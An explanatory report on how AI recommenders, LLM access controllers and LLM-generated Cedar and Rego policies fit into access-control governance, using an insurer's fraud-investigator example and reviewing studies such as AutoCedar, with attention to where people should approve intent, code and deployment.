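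Google Cloud's recommender doesn't analyse roles that apply only under a condition, such as during certain hours, and can take up to ten days to analyse a new role. A missing recommendation can therefore mean either that the access is appropriate or that the recommender hasn't analysed it. The screen should show which. The insurer could also add a few randomly chosen, unflagged permissions to each review to get an idea of how much the software misses.

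An AI's reports can disclose information. Microsoft's agent read employment records and past access requests, and its summaries could show reviewers facts they had no permission to see outside the review. Even when AI may report on its own, someone must decide what it may read and who may receive its reports.

These recommenders mostly propose narrower access, so the main risk is locking out someone who needs it. The case for letting them act alone is therefore strongest where the organisation can restore access quickly and losing it for a day would do little harm. It is weakest for emergency access, where their findings are also least reliable.

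### Advice on a single access request

AI can also advise on one person's request to use data. The best-documented example here is the controller from the University of Arkansas at Little Rock described in *Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance*. Its six stages run in this order:

1. Read the request and the relevant policies to find the purpose, how long the requester wants to keep the data and who else would receive them.
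2. Check the requester's identity, role, clearance and separation of duties.
3. Look up how sensitive the data are, including fields that become sensitive in combination.
4. Judge whether there is a legitimate business need, and for how long.
5. Identify the laws and internal policies that apply.
6. Weigh the results and answer "approve", "deny" or "conditional".

A conditional answer grants access with safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. The model receives the policies and descriptions of the data but not the data themselves, which limits what it could leak.

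Ten fixed rules, or gates, can force a refusal before the final stage. The controller must refuse if:

- the requester's identity or role is missing;
- the request gives no purpose;
- access would break separation of duties;
- the data are restricted financial records and the requester lacks clearance;
- the data would leave the organisation without a sharing agreement;
- the data would cross a border without the data protection officer's approval;
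- personal data would train a model without coding or aggregation;
- the requester wants to keep the data longer than policy allows;
- an outside processor has no data-processing agreement;
- no relevant policy exists.

The gates' rules are fixed, but the facts they test depend on the language model's interpretation. In the published algorithm, the software applies the gates to the output of the first five stages, which the model helps produce. For example, if an investigator gives her purpose as "operational needs", something has to determine whether that counts as a purpose before the gate can refuse her.

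The paper's worked example shows how much room this leaves. An analyst asks for a year of transactions to build a model that predicts which customers will leave. The controller approves the request on the condition that she codes the personal data. The gate on personal data, read literally, would block the request because she hasn't offered to code anything.

### Fourteen cases

The researchers tested the controller on 14 invented requests to made-up organisations in finance, healthcare and technology. Each request had a correct answer, and the researchers compared the model's answers before and after applying the gates:

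| Correct answer | Requests | Model alone | With the gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 4 | 4 approved | 4 approved |
| Deny | 5 | 2 denied, 3 conditional | 5 denied |
| Conditional | 5 | 4 conditional, 1 approved | 4 conditional, 1 approved |

The number of exact matches rose from 10 with the model alone to 13 with the gates, but the uncertainty is large because there were so few requests. The 95% confidence interval is 45% to 88% for the model alone and 69% to 99% with the gates. For the requests that should be denied, a perfect five out of five is still compatible with a system that fails to refuse about four in ten. Both versions answered the same requests. Three answers changed from wrong to right, and none changed from right to wrong. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would be improvements one time in eight.

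The gates also fit the errors suspiciously well. The three corrected requests were a vague one for customer data, one for profit margins from someone without clearance, and one to share data with a third party without an agreement. Each has a gate that covers it exactly, and the researchers didn't test the gates on new requests.

*Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance* also reports that false approvals fell from three in five to none, but by its own formula the rate was zero out of five both before and after the gates. The formula counts a false approval only when the controller answers "approve" to a request it should deny, and all three errors were conditional answers. Those answers were still real errors, because they granted conditional access to people who should have had none, and the gates did remove them.

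The measure leaves out the one outright approval that was wrong. Someone asked for historical sales data, and the correct answer was to grant access with safeguards. The controller approved the request without them, and the gates made no difference. According to a note in the paper, later processing changed this answer to "conditional", but the final table still lists it as an approval. All four of the model's original errors were too permissive. Four errors are too few to establish a tendency, but they are a reason to check such a model's approvals more carefully than its refusals.

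The researchers wanted to know whether the controller decides as well as human reviewers and rule-based software. They conclude that it outperforms both, but they report no results for either. Experts judged whether each decision met governance standards and rated the written explanations between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5, but human reviewers did not decide the same 14 requests.

The experts' judgement of the decisions is also hard to interpret, because all 14 passed both before and after the gates. Either the four mismatches were acceptable in practice, which makes the gates less necessary, or the experts applied too loose a standard to notice them. A comparison with rule-based software would have been especially useful, since simple rules made all three corrections. The controller usually answered in under a minute, which is probably faster than a committee, but the study doesn't show that its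 decisions are better.

### Warning the owner or asking for consent

*Data Product MCP* (Tonnarelli, Scaramuzza and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a smaller role when someone requests access. The system lets employees ask questions about company data in a chat. An AI agent finds a suitable dataset and, if the employee lacks access, files a request. A second AI component compares the request with the organisation's policies and the terms attached to the data. It sends any warnings, such as those about personal information, to the data owner, who approves or refuses the request.

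The owner depends on AI for the stated purpose as well as the warning, because the agent writes the purpose by inferring it from the employee's question. She therefore reads one program's account of what the employee wants and another program's assessment of it. She may have to ask the employee directly for information that neither provides.

The system also lets the owner set rules for automatic approval, for example for data that aren't critical. In one demonstration, an employee asks for the main reasons behind support tickets and gets access immediately. With such a rule, the owner approves a class of requests in advance, much as the insurer's head of claims does when he approves a Cedar rule.

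The model has a larger role after access is granted. It checks whether each query's purpose fits the terms before the query runs, and can block the query without asking anyone. In another demonstration, an employee who already has access to customer data asks for a list of top customers for a luxury email campaign. The system refuses because the terms don't allow that use. In an earlier demonstration, the system answered the question "Who are our top customers?" An employee who asked that without mentioning the campaign might well get the same names. The check can stop misuse when employees state their purpose, but it has little information for detecting misuse when they hide it.

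Tonnarelli and colleagues showed the demonstrations at an industry conference and in a webinar, and 16 people then answered a survey. This evaluation doesn't measure how often the warnings or refusals were right. Ten of the respondents would accept only small, rare errors in production. Respondents also raised concerns about letting language models make security decisions at all, as the check before each query appears to do.

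*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* has a third outcome, "Approve", which lets the policy itself specify when a person must be involved. The insurer could write rules that let investigators open flagged claims, refuse the marketing staff, and suspend any request to open a colleague's own claim until a manager consents. The Arkansas controller instead involves a person when it is uncertain and finds no suitable safeguard. A model can be wrong without being uncertain, so the kind of request is a better trigger for the cases that matter most.

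Even so, AI can influence which requests need a person's approval. The architecture, from the company SuperAgentX AI, lets a language model score each request for signs of attack before the engine applies the rules. A policy can then require approval for requests that score above a threshold set by a person. If a harmful request scores low, nobody has to approve it unless another rule requires approval. The insurer should therefore use these scores only to add to the approvals its rules already require, never to waive them.

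### When a suggestion becomes a decision

A recommendation has no effect until someone accepts it. But ordinary settings and habits can remove that requirement while the software still labels its output a recommendation.

Google's recommender leaves every change to a person, but Google Cloud also advises customers on how to apply its recommendations automatically. It warns that it can't guarantee that nobody will lose access they need. It suggests, as one option, automating most changes and manually reviewing those that affect many permissions or a particular role. Google Cloud also offers a ready-made procedure that automatically applies recommendations to accounts that belong to programs. Once customers switch it on, they no longer decide on each change. That can be reasonable for a program's unused permissions, but switching it on changes how the organisation governs access, so it needs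 its own approval.

Acceptance by default is less visible. Microsoft lets administrators choose whether the software leaves access unchanged, removes it, approves it or follows its own recommendation when a reviewer doesn't respond in time. Suppose the insurer has chosen the last option and set the results to apply automatically, and the analysts' manager is on holiday when the review of the claims application closes. None of the 40 analysts has opened the application in the past 30 days, so the software recommends denying access to each of them. All 40 lose access without anyone having made the decision. Microsoft's manual warns that this combination of settings could revoke all access to a resource. Leaving access unchanged would be a safer default for the analysts, though removing it might be safer for outside guests whom nobody remembers inviting.

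One-click acceptance involves a person only briefly. AWS provides links in its console to help delete unused roles, keys and passwords, and Google Cloud explains how to apply all the recommendations for a project at once and, if necessary, reverse them. This can save time for someone who has looked at each item, but otherwise the person is only passing on the software's choice. Microsoft lets administrators require reviewers to give a reason for each decision, which at least slows down unconsidered decisions. That safeguard is weaker when an AI agent has already written a plausible reason that the reviewer can copy.

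Even approvers who read everything they open may never reach the bottom of a ranked list, so the ranking can determine which findings they review. Google Cloud gives its lowest severity rating to every finding that a program in one project can act as a program in another. Yet its advice on an initial clean-up puts recommendations linked to these findings among the first to address, because an attacker could use this access to move from project to project. An approver who sorts findings by severity would leave them for last and might never reach them. Microsoft promoted its agent as a way to direct reviewers to where they need to act, so that they don't spend hours on every line, which means that access the agent doesn't highlight will probably remain in place.

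The insurer can test whether its approvers make their own decisions or just accept the software's recommendations. For a sample of cases, it could hide the recommendation until the approver has recorded her own answer, then compare the two. If they often differ when she can't see the recommendation but almost never when she can, the software is making most of the decisions. One explanation would be automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it independently.

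Microsoft's reviews already allow something similar between human reviewers. An administrator can set up two or three stages with different reviewers and hide earlier decisions from later reviewers. She also chooses whose access goes on to the next stage. If she sends on only the people the first reviewer denied, the second reviewer can catch a wrongful removal but will never see access the first approved out of habit.

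## Who should define the final policy when AI can write it?

Defining the final policy means deciding what it should allow and writing that decision as rules. At the insurer, the head of claims has made the decisions and a security engineer has written the rules. AI can now write the rules in seconds, and it can also propose answers to questions the head of claims hasn't considered. Deciding what to allow and writing the rules require different knowledge and go wrong in different ways, so an organisation should decide separately who approves each.

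### A rule that runs and is still wrong

Suppose the insurer's 12 fraud investigators now work in three regional teams of four, and each team is responsible for 1,000 of the 3,000 flagged claims. The head of claims writes: "Fraud investigators may view flagged claims assigned to their team." An AI system turns his sentence into Cedar:

```
permit (
    principal,
    action == Action::"viewClaim",
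    resource is Claim
)
when {
    principal.role == "fraud investigator" &&
    resource.fraudFlag &&
    context.authentication.usedMFA
};
```

The rule lets a member of any fraud team view every flagged claim, but the head of claims meant only members of the team assigned to that claim. A busy reader could miss the error because the rule compiles and mentions investigators, the fraud flag and the stronger login the insurer requires. To express what the head of claims meant, the first condition would have to be `principal in resource.assignedTeam`. The AI system's version (the role rule) allows 36,000 pairings of investigator and claim, while the corrected version (the team rule) allows 12,000.

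Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy list "for their team" among the qualifiers that language models silently drop. Models can also mishandle exceptions. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, describe a company that lets its finance managers pay invoices only in working hours. Each invoice also needs approval, unless the manager is using the company's own network. This exception removes only the approval requirement. If a model writes it as a separate permit rule, managers on the company network can pay invoices at any hour. Each rule looks reasonable by itself, so a reader will see the fault only by considering the rules together.

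### How a formal check works

A policy can be treated as the set of requests it permits. Two policies are equivalent if they permit the same requests, even if they look nothing alike.

Write S(P) for the set of requests that policy P permits. To find out whether a new policy grants anything the old one didn't, a tool checks whether one set lies inside the other:

```
S(new) ⊆ S(old)
```

Cedar's analysis tool translates both policies into logical formulas and uses a solver to check whether any request satisfies the new policy but not the old one. If none exists, the inclusion holds for every possible request, including those nobody would think to test. If one exists, the solver can return it as a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues attribute this certainty to Cedar being deliberately less expressive than a general programming language, which allows a solver to decide questions whose answers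 testers could only estimate.

Comparing the role rule with the team rule produces a counterexample in each direction. An investigator from the northern team can open a flagged southern claim under the role rule but not under the team rule. Conversely, the solver could return a member of the northern team who isn't an investigator, such as an assistant, because the insurer's data definitions don't exclude such a person, even if it employs none today.

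A check of this kind needs something to compare the policy with. If the insurer adopts the role rule as its statement of intent, the role rule passes because it is being compared with itself. The solver can show that two descriptions agree, but not that either describes what the head of claims wants.

Amazon's AgentCore service, which drafts Cedar policies from plain English, uses this kind of analysis. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) points out that the service checks drafts for general faults, such as rules that can never apply or rules that conflict, but doesn't compare them with a reviewed statement of each requirement. The role rule would probably pass these checks, since it permits some requests, refuses others and conflicts with nothing.

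### How often AI writes the right rule

Zhou and colleagues asked two leading models to write Cedar policies for 375 invented requirements in English. Each requirement came with a schema, which lists the types of record, attributes and actions that a policy may refer to. The models had one attempt at each requirement, and the researchers tested the results against formal conditions. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar 98% of the time and a correct policy 34% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 100% and 31%. Knowing that a policy compiles therefore gives an approver very little evidence that it is correct.

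These scores are strict because a policy that fails one condition counts as wrong. Both models passed roughly 70% of the individual conditions. AutoCedar, the system Vatsa and colleagues built, also generated the conditions, and in a separate test it got about one target in ten wrong. Errors in the conditions may therefore explain some of the failures, but probably not two-thirds of them.

Models can also describe policies fluently without being able to apply them. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) tested models on 587 AWS policies. Each model explained a policy in English and then, in a fresh session, rebuilt it from the explanation. The best model, Grok 3, produced an equivalent policy 93.7% of the time, while models without a reasoning mode managed between 15% and 46%. The models also read each policy and judged whether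 it would allow each of 20 requests. Half the requests were allowed, so guessing would have scored 50%. The reasoning models scored 59% to 68%. These models are older than GPT-6 Astra, but the results are a reason not to approve a policy based on a model's own explanation.

Training can close part of the gap. Zhou and colleagues trained two small open models, first on about 4,400 verified policies and then with feedback from Cedar's tools. In the most successful version, the model attempts a problem eight times. If every attempt fails, the software selects up to four of the checks that most attempts failed. It then prompts the model again with a description of one failed check and, where possible, a counterexample. Training rewards the successful answers so that the model can learn to find them without the hint.

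Training raised the smaller model's accuracy from 3% to 47%, above both leading models, which had not received that training. The smaller model was still wrong more than half the time. The researchers trained each model only once, and the final stage accounted for just 15 of the 375 test cases, so the exact benefit of that stage is uncertain.

A narrower task gave much better results. Zhou and colleagues invented a single organisation with a fixed schema and six actions, and trained the small model on 1,024 of its cases with a different method. The model then solved 243 of 256 new combinations of rules, or 95%, up from 8% before this training. The approach might suit an insurer, because its vocabulary changes slowly. But the insurer would need about a thousand verified examples, and someone would have to check that those examples expressed what the insurer wanted.

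Vatsa, Hall and Eiers argue that using language models to write policy creates a dilemma they call the Verifiable Synthesis Paradox. If an administrator supplies a complete and unambiguous specification, ordinary software can compile it and nobody needs a language model. If the specification is ambiguous, there is nothing to verify the model's interpretation against. This is a fair objection to translating a requirement in one step, but it does not rule out using the model to help turn an ambiguous document into a complete specification while a person settles the ambiguities.

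### Settling the target before writing the code

AutoCedar, first published in July 2026 and later revised, is designed for that use. It starts from a document of access requirements in English and builds a target, a formal statement of what the final policy must and must not permit. It writes the policy only after a reviewer has approved the pieces from which it calculates the target. The insurer's document might contain four sentences:

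1. Fraud investigators may view flagged claims assigned to their team.
2. Claims managers may view any claim.
3. Nobody may view a claim without using more than one proof of identity to log in.
4. The system refuses any request not described here.

AutoCedar deals with vocabulary first. A language model proposes schema atoms, each of which declares one thing that policies may refer to, and the reviewer approves or rejects each atom. In Vatsa and colleagues' example, a musician wants to share an album with her band. A careless schema gives each user a role, with "band member" as one possible value, so a member of any band could download the album. A better schema links the album to its band and the band to its members. Later checks cannot catch the mistake in the careless schema because they all use the vocabulary it defines. The insurer's "fraud investigator" role has the same defect.

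The model then creates an intent map, which records how the sentences combine. The insurer's map has two routes to a claim, one for investigators and one for claims managers, and a login requirement that applies to both. These relationships are often ambiguous in English. For example, "Claims managers may also view claims" could add a route or add a condition to the existing one, so that only investigators who are also managers qualify.

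The map also records whether the list of routes is complete. Sentence 4 settles this for the insurer. Without it, AutoCedar would ask the reviewer, whose answer could matter more than all the others. If the reviewer said the list was open, a final policy that let marketing staff view every claim would pass, provided they logged in properly.

Next, the model writes condition atoms, each a short Cedar rule that encodes one sentence. Automatic checks reject atoms that can't be right because they don't fit the schema, permit nothing, permit everything or can raise an error. The reviewer then sees each remaining atom in plain English beside its source sentence and has to judge whether it captures what the sentence means.

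From the approved pieces, AutoCedar calculates floors and ceilings. A floor contains requests that the final policy must permit, and a ceiling marks the limit of what it may permit:

```
S(floor) ⊆ S(policy)        for every floor
S(policy) ⊆ S(ceiling)      for every ceiling
```

Each ceiling applies only to one type of request, such as staff viewing claims. For the insurer, the pieces look like this:

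| Piece | What it contains | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Schema atom | One term that policies may use | Each claim has an assigned team |
| Intent map | How the sentences combine | Two routes to a claim, both subject to the login requirement, and no others |
| Condition atom | One sentence, in Cedar | The requester belongs to the claim's assigned team, and the claim has a fraud flag |
| Floor | Requests the policy must permit | A member of the assigned team who logs in properly views a flagged claim |
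| Ceiling | The limit on what the policy may permit | Only those team members and claims managers view claims, and only after logging in properly |

The reviewer approves the schema atoms, the intent map and the condition atoms, but never has to read the floors or ceilings.

The model now writes the policy, and Cedar's tools compare it with every floor and ceiling. If the policy permits something outside a ceiling, the model receives the counterexample and an instruction to tighten the rules. If the policy refuses something inside a floor, the instruction is to loosen them. The floors and ceilings stay fixed, so the model can't pass by weakening them. After 20 failed attempts, AutoCedar stops and returns no policy. In one run on the requirements for a conference-management system, the first draft stopped reviewers from reading reviews they had submitted, and the second passed all 79 checks.

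Counterexamples make such repairs much more successful. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues let their partly trained small model retry its failed policies. Telling the model only that it had failed raised its success rate by two percentage points, while describing the failed checks and giving counterexamples raised it by 21 points.

AutoCedar needs a language model least for writing the policy itself. Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that simply joining the floors would produce a policy that meets any target AutoCedar calculates. Ordinary software could therefore encode the policy once the specification is complete. The model is most useful for drafting the specification, where a mistake also does the most harm.

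The target also has a gap, because it covers only the actions the document mentions. If the insurer's requirements don't mention exporting claims, a policy that let everyone export them would pass every check against the target. Cedar denies exports by default, but the model could add a rule permitting them, and AutoCedar would not reject it.

AutoCedar keeps a record that links each sentence to its atoms and checks, for use in later changes. If the head of claims decides that managers should see only their own region's claims, the system withdraws approval from the atom for sentence 2, has the model rewrite that atom and submits the new version for review. It then recalculates the target and tests a new policy against the whole target. The head of claims doesn't have to approve the investigators' rule again, and he can be sure that the new policy still meets that rule.

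### Nineteen wrong policies that passed

Vatsa and colleagues first tested whether models can meet a target that someone else has supplied. Their benchmark, CedarBench, contains 221 tasks, each with a schema and a target. AutoCedar met every target with both models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, in fewer than three drafts on average and for less than five cents a task. On 100 of the tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 85 times when given only the schema and the description, 94 times with the ordinary output of Cedar's tools, and every time with AutoCedar's more specific instructions.

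To test whether AutoCedar sets the right target, the researchers built 200 structured specifications across 43 subject areas and used ordinary software to compile each one into a reference policy, so every case had a known answer. A language model then rewrote each specification as an English requirement. AutoCedar produced a policy equivalent to the reference in 178 cases (89%). The same underlying model did so in 132 cases (66%) when asked to write the policy directly.

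Three of AutoCedar's runs didn't finish. The other 197 policies all passed their own checks, but 19 of them, almost one in ten, were wrong because of errors in the target. Nearly all of the 19 gave too much access. In 16 cases, a floor required access that the reference refused. In two, a ceiling ruled out access that the reference allowed, and one case had both faults.

The rate may well be higher in practice. The requirements came from structured specifications, so they were more explicit than most real documents. AutoCedar also received a correct schema, which removed the risk of a "band member" mistake.

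The researchers also used real requirements documents, from which they derived 316 requests with expected answers. AutoCedar and the direct approach each had to write a schema for these documents. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of the requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. The direct approach could express 253 and decided 109 correctly. Most of the difference came from one health-records system, where the direct approach used generic record types that could express more of the requests but lost distinctions the rules depended on. On the other two systems, it decided 58 of its 64 expressible requests correctly. A poor schema can therefore cause a policy to decide many requests incorrectly even when the model writes reasonable rules.

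Vatsa and colleagues did not evaluate review by people, so none of this establishes how well AutoCedar works with human reviewers. Someone at the insurer might have caught most of the 19 faulty targets, or none of them. A language model can also replace the person at every point of review. In that case, AI drafts and approves the target, then writes a policy that passes the resulting test, and the head of claims has approved only the original four sentences.

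The researchers ran a study in which 14 participants saw a requirement, an access request and extracts from two anonymous policies, and chose the policy that handled the request better. Participants picked AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers. This suggests that AutoCedar's policies make their limits easier to see, but the study did not test whether people would notice an omission in a target shown on its own, which is much harder than comparing two finished policies.

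### Other things to check a policy against

Other systems use different references, and what each one can catch depends on where its reference comes from.

RAGent, a 2024 system, retrieved passages from an organisation's own documents to help the model use the right terms. Researchers now use its annotated requirements for testing, and Vatsa and colleagues derived their 316 requests from them.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy check generated Rego with tests. Their system splits a sentence into parts such as subject, action and condition, and limits the model to terms in the organisation's schema. It then generates requests that the policy should allow and requests it should refuse. The system produced a policy that passed every check for 50.3% of 372 statements from an existing dataset, compared with 15.3% for a single prompt to the same model. Much of that gap arose because the single prompt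 produced code for only 77 statements. On those 77, the system got 70 right and the single prompt 57.

"Right" here means that the policy compiled, met style rules and passed the generated tests. The system splits the sentence into parts and uses the same parts for the policy and the tests, so if it overlooks "assigned to their team", both the rule and its tests will omit it. Two other checks look at the original wording, one for phrases such as "their own records" and one for statuses such as "pending". They eliminated those omissions in the evaluation, but only 14 statements were relevant, and neither check looks for teams.

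Back-translation checks a generated rule against its source sentence. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) have a model fill in a fixed template for each sentence, and ordinary software turns the template into rules. The software then writes each rule back as a plain English sentence, and a language model judges whether the original states the same thing. A few simple checks also look for signs of misreading. A person reviews only the rules or sentences the system flags.

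The researchers tried this on 714 sentences from real requirements documents. They marked the results without knowing which system had produced them and found errors in 31. The check flagged 75 sentences, or 10.5%, including 26 of the 31 errors. If reviewers corrected every flagged error, fewer than 1% of the sentences would still be wrong. That would make reading a tenth of the material worthwhile, but the study counted flags and didn't test whether reviewers would make the right corrections.

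The five errors it missed were close to the original wording, and three of them left out a condition. The insurer's role rule has the same kind of error. Written back as "Fraud investigators may view flagged claims", it is close enough to the head of claims's sentence that a model might accept it.

Habib and colleagues also found that an approved sentence can lose its meaning after approval. They wrote their policies for NIST's reference engine, which can't evaluate conditions such as "before registration closes", so in the ordinary version of their output, 98 of 715 permissions would apply at all times. They recommend a stricter version that withholds those permissions and lists them for the application to check. An approver who reads only the English couldn't tell which version the engine had received.

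Some organisations have no written requirements to check a policy against. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang et al., 2026) infers the policy from an application's code, comments and documentation. One set of models writes the policy, and different models use the same material to write test requests with expected answers. The researchers applied this to 228 public software projects. They couldn't treat the projects' existing policies as correct, because 41% to 56% of them, depending on the policy language, failed that language's validation tool. After automatic repair, at least 99% of the generated policies were valid. Their decisions matched the expected answers 82% to 87% of the time for Cedar, 76% to 80% for Rego, and at least 98% for OpenFGA, a language based on relationships between users and objects.

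People checked 390 of the test requests and judged more than 90% correct in each language, but "correct" meant only that the project's material supported the answer. If a programmer forgot a restriction and the documentation doesn't mention it, the policy and the tests will both leave it out. The model also has instructions to follow the code where the sources conflict, so it may turn an old mistake into official policy. The tests cover only part of each policy. A single set of tests exercised between 56% and 70% of the Cedar rules, whereas a formal comparison covers every possible request.

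In one of the projects, a policy decision could be mistaken for a technical improvement. The existing policy let one named user view an album called "DoePublicPhotos", and the new policy let any logged-in user view it. Mostofa and colleagues count this as a sensible generalisation, which fits the album's name. All 16 test requests agreed with the new policy, but the tests came from models that had been given the same evidence. Somebody with authority over the photos should decide whether to open the album to every logged-in user.

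### Approving the code

Some organisations will want a person to approve the encoded rules line by line, because the engine enforces the code even where the accompanying summary differs from it. A reader may also notice things outside any target, such as a rule about exporting claims or a permission for one named employee. Cedar and Rego are much easier to read than ordinary application code, and Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy chose Rego partly so that non-technical users could check the results.

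A policy can be hard to understand even when each line is readable. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers describe a musician who wants to make some of her files public. Her AWS policy first allows everyone to read every file, then denies access to all files except those that match two patterns. Someone reading only the first statement would think she had made every file public, when she has shared only two kinds. To judge the policy, the reader has to know that a denial overrides a permission and work out a double negative.

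To approve code properly, a person has to understand how permit and forbid rules combine, what happens when an attribute is missing and where each attribute's value comes from. The insurer's security engineer understands all this, but she may see nothing wrong with the role rule because she doesn't know that investigators are supposed to stay within their own region. The head of claims knows that but can't confidently read `principal in resource.assignedTeam`. Having both of them sign the code would not solve this, since each might rely on the other for the part they can't judge.

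Software can narrow the gap by describing what a policy permits. PolicySummarizer, a tool by Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, first derives an exact pattern for the permitted requests. A language model then simplifies the pattern, and the tool measures how closely the two versions agree. If the agreement falls below a threshold the user sets, the tool shows the exact pattern instead. Across 746 policies from three cloud providers, the average similarity was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match.

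The tool can also describe the difference between two policies, which an approver needs when a policy changes. In the researchers' user study, it raised accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing a change from 39% to 93%. The descriptions cover only what the policy does, so the reader still has to know what it should do. A similarity of 0.93 still allows errors, so for sensitive data the insurer should set the threshold high or require the exact pattern.

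### Approving the intent

The alternative is for a person to approve the statement of intent, with examples and boundary cases, while a verifier checks the code against it. This puts the questions to somebody who can answer them. The head of claims needs no Cedar, but he does need authority over the data, a good knowledge of the work and some patience with unlikely situations. Here are his answers to five cases, along with what each version of the rule would do:

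| Request | Head of claims | Role rule | Team rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A northern investigator opens a flagged northern claim | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| The same investigator opens a flagged southern claim | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| The northern team's assistant opens a flagged northern claim | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
| A northern investigator opens a flagged northern claim that she made herself | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
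| A northern investigator reopens a northern claim the day after its flag was removed, to finish her report | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |

The team rule, which looked correct, and the role rule each get three of the five cases wrong. The final policy has to require both the investigator's role and the assigned team, exclude people's own claims, and allow some extra time after a flag is removed. The four sentences given to AutoCedar include neither the exclusion nor the extra time, so a target built faithfully from them would get both wrong.

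By comparing the two rules, a solver can find the cases with the southern claim and the assistant, where the rules disagree, but not the other two mistakes, which both rules make. Someone has to think of those cases. A language model can suggest candidates, and so can the investigators, who know how their work differs from the official description. The head of claims then has to decide each case, because the logs and code don't determine whether an investigator should be able to open her own claim.

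A person who approves intent can miss a bad combination of individually reasonable statements, and may start approving atoms without thinking when there are dozens of them. The design affects how much people have to read. With AutoCedar, a person reviews each atom separately, while back-translation sends a person about one sentence in ten. The insurer could ask the head of claims about every sentence that widens access and use automatic flags for the rest.

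This approach still requires technical skill. Representing a fraud investigator by job title or by team membership determines which rules the insurer can express, even though the choice looks like a database detail. The head of claims might approve a field called "role" without realising that it prevents the rules from distinguishing between regions. The security engineer should therefore explain the schema to him with examples, such as the system being unable to tell a northern investigator from a southern one. They need to approve the schema together because neither can judge it alone.

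| What the approver examines | Skill required | What may slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded rules | Reading the policy language and working out how its rules combine | Access that the rules grant correctly but the owner never wanted |
| Statements of intent | Authority over the data and knowledge of the work | Ambiguous words and requirements that nobody wrote down |
| Boundary cases | Knowledge of how the work departs from the official description | Cases that nobody thought of |
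| Schema | Knowing how the work is organised and how the records represent it | Distinctions that the records can't express |

The evidence favours making the statement of intent the main thing people approve. AutoCedar's completed policies were wrong only where their targets were wrong, and leading models still write incorrect rules too often for their code to be trusted unchecked. A verifier compares code with a target more thoroughly than a human reader can. However, no study here compares human approval of intent with human approval of code, so this conclusion rests on where the errors arose, not on a measured difference in what people catch.

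The insurer's security engineer should still read the final code, but only to look for names of individual people, actions that the target doesn't cover, and conditions that the engine can't enforce. If the insurer has no formal verifier, or its policy language doesn't support one, she has to check all of the code, and the boundary cases become tests to run against the finished policy.

Those cases are worth keeping in any event, because the insurer can run all five again when the AI system next proposes a change. If an answer changes, the proposal goes back to the head of claims, because it alters something he decided. The cases let him check in a minute whether the policy still does what he approved, but the insurer needs a trial in report-only mode to see how the policy will affect real traffic.

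## What should a person approve before a policy takes effect?

A policy can match exactly what the head of claims wants and still cause harm on the day it takes effect. The insurer's policy now handles all five of his cases. Investigators may view flagged claims assigned to their own team, except claims they made themselves, and they keep access for a week after someone removes a flag. The same change deletes the rule that lets the analysts' team view every claim. The security manager has to decide whether to apply the change, when, and to which people first.

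### Why a correct policy can still go wrong

The people who defined the policy may never have looked at the data it depends on. Every claim should have an assigned team, but suppose the insurer copied its older claims from a system that didn't record one. When Cedar evaluates the investigators' rule on one of these claims, it gets an error and skips the rule, so the investigator can't open the claim. The formal checks wouldn't find this fault because they use the schema, not the actual records.

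The software that enforces a policy can also change. Conditional Access is the part of Entra, Microsoft's identity service, that decides at each sign-in whether to let someone in and what extra proof to require. Help Net Security's *Conditional Access enforcement change coming to Microsoft Entra* (2026) reports that Microsoft planned to change how it enforces policies that cover all resources with some exclusions. Between March and June 2026, it would start applying them to certain sign-ins that it had previously let through. Users could then be asked for a second proof of identity even though nobody in their organisation had edited a policy, and the results of tests run before the change might no longer hold.

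A person should also approve when the policy takes effect. If the analysts lose access the morning after a storm, when they are due to help, customers wait longer for their money, whereas nobody would notice the loss in a quiet week. Microsoft advises administrators not to let a gradual rollout start on a weekend or holiday, in case somebody needs to pause it.

Once the policy is live, the engine applies it to the next request, so deployment is the last point where a person can prevent a mistake from doing harm.

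### How Microsoft's agent takes a policy live

Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent finds gaps in an organisation's sign-in policies, drafts changes and helps introduce them. Every 24 hours, it scans all the organisation's Conditional Access policies and looks for users, applications and AI agents that appeared in the past day without suitable protection. It also checks its earlier suggestions to avoid repeating them. Each run covers at most 300 users and 150 applications. If the insurer added 500 employees in one day by buying a rival, one run couldn't review them all, so an empty list of suggestions wouldn't show that everyone was protected.

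The agent may suggest changing an existing policy or adding a new one, such as a policy that blocks outdated sign-in methods. It can also propose merging two policies that differ in at most two conditions or controls. It flags policies with unusually many exceptions, which leave gaps, and policies with none, which could lock everyone out. Administrators can give it written instructions, for example to exempt emergency accounts from any policy that requires extra proof of identity.

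Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent creates new policies in report-only mode. At each sign-in, the system evaluates the policy and logs what it would have done, but doesn't enforce it. Microsoft originally let the agent create these policies by itself unless an administrator chose to require approval first. It has since reversed that default, and according to Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent Settings*, the agent can't create even a report-only policy until an administrator allows it to. Under either setting, an administrator has to turn the policy on, and the agent changes an existing policy only after an administrator approves the change.

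A person should approve trials too, because they can have side effects. Microsoft's *How to review and apply suggestions from the Conditional Access optimization agent* warns that a report-only policy on device compliance can repeatedly prompt people on Apple and Android devices to choose a security certificate.

When the administrator reviews a suggestion, she sees a summary, the full policy with any changes highlighted, and a graph of its likely impact with a sample of the sign-ins it would affect. She can download a list of affected users and applications, and open a map of the steps that led to the suggestion. She can then apply it, hide it for 14 days, or mark it as reviewed without applying it.

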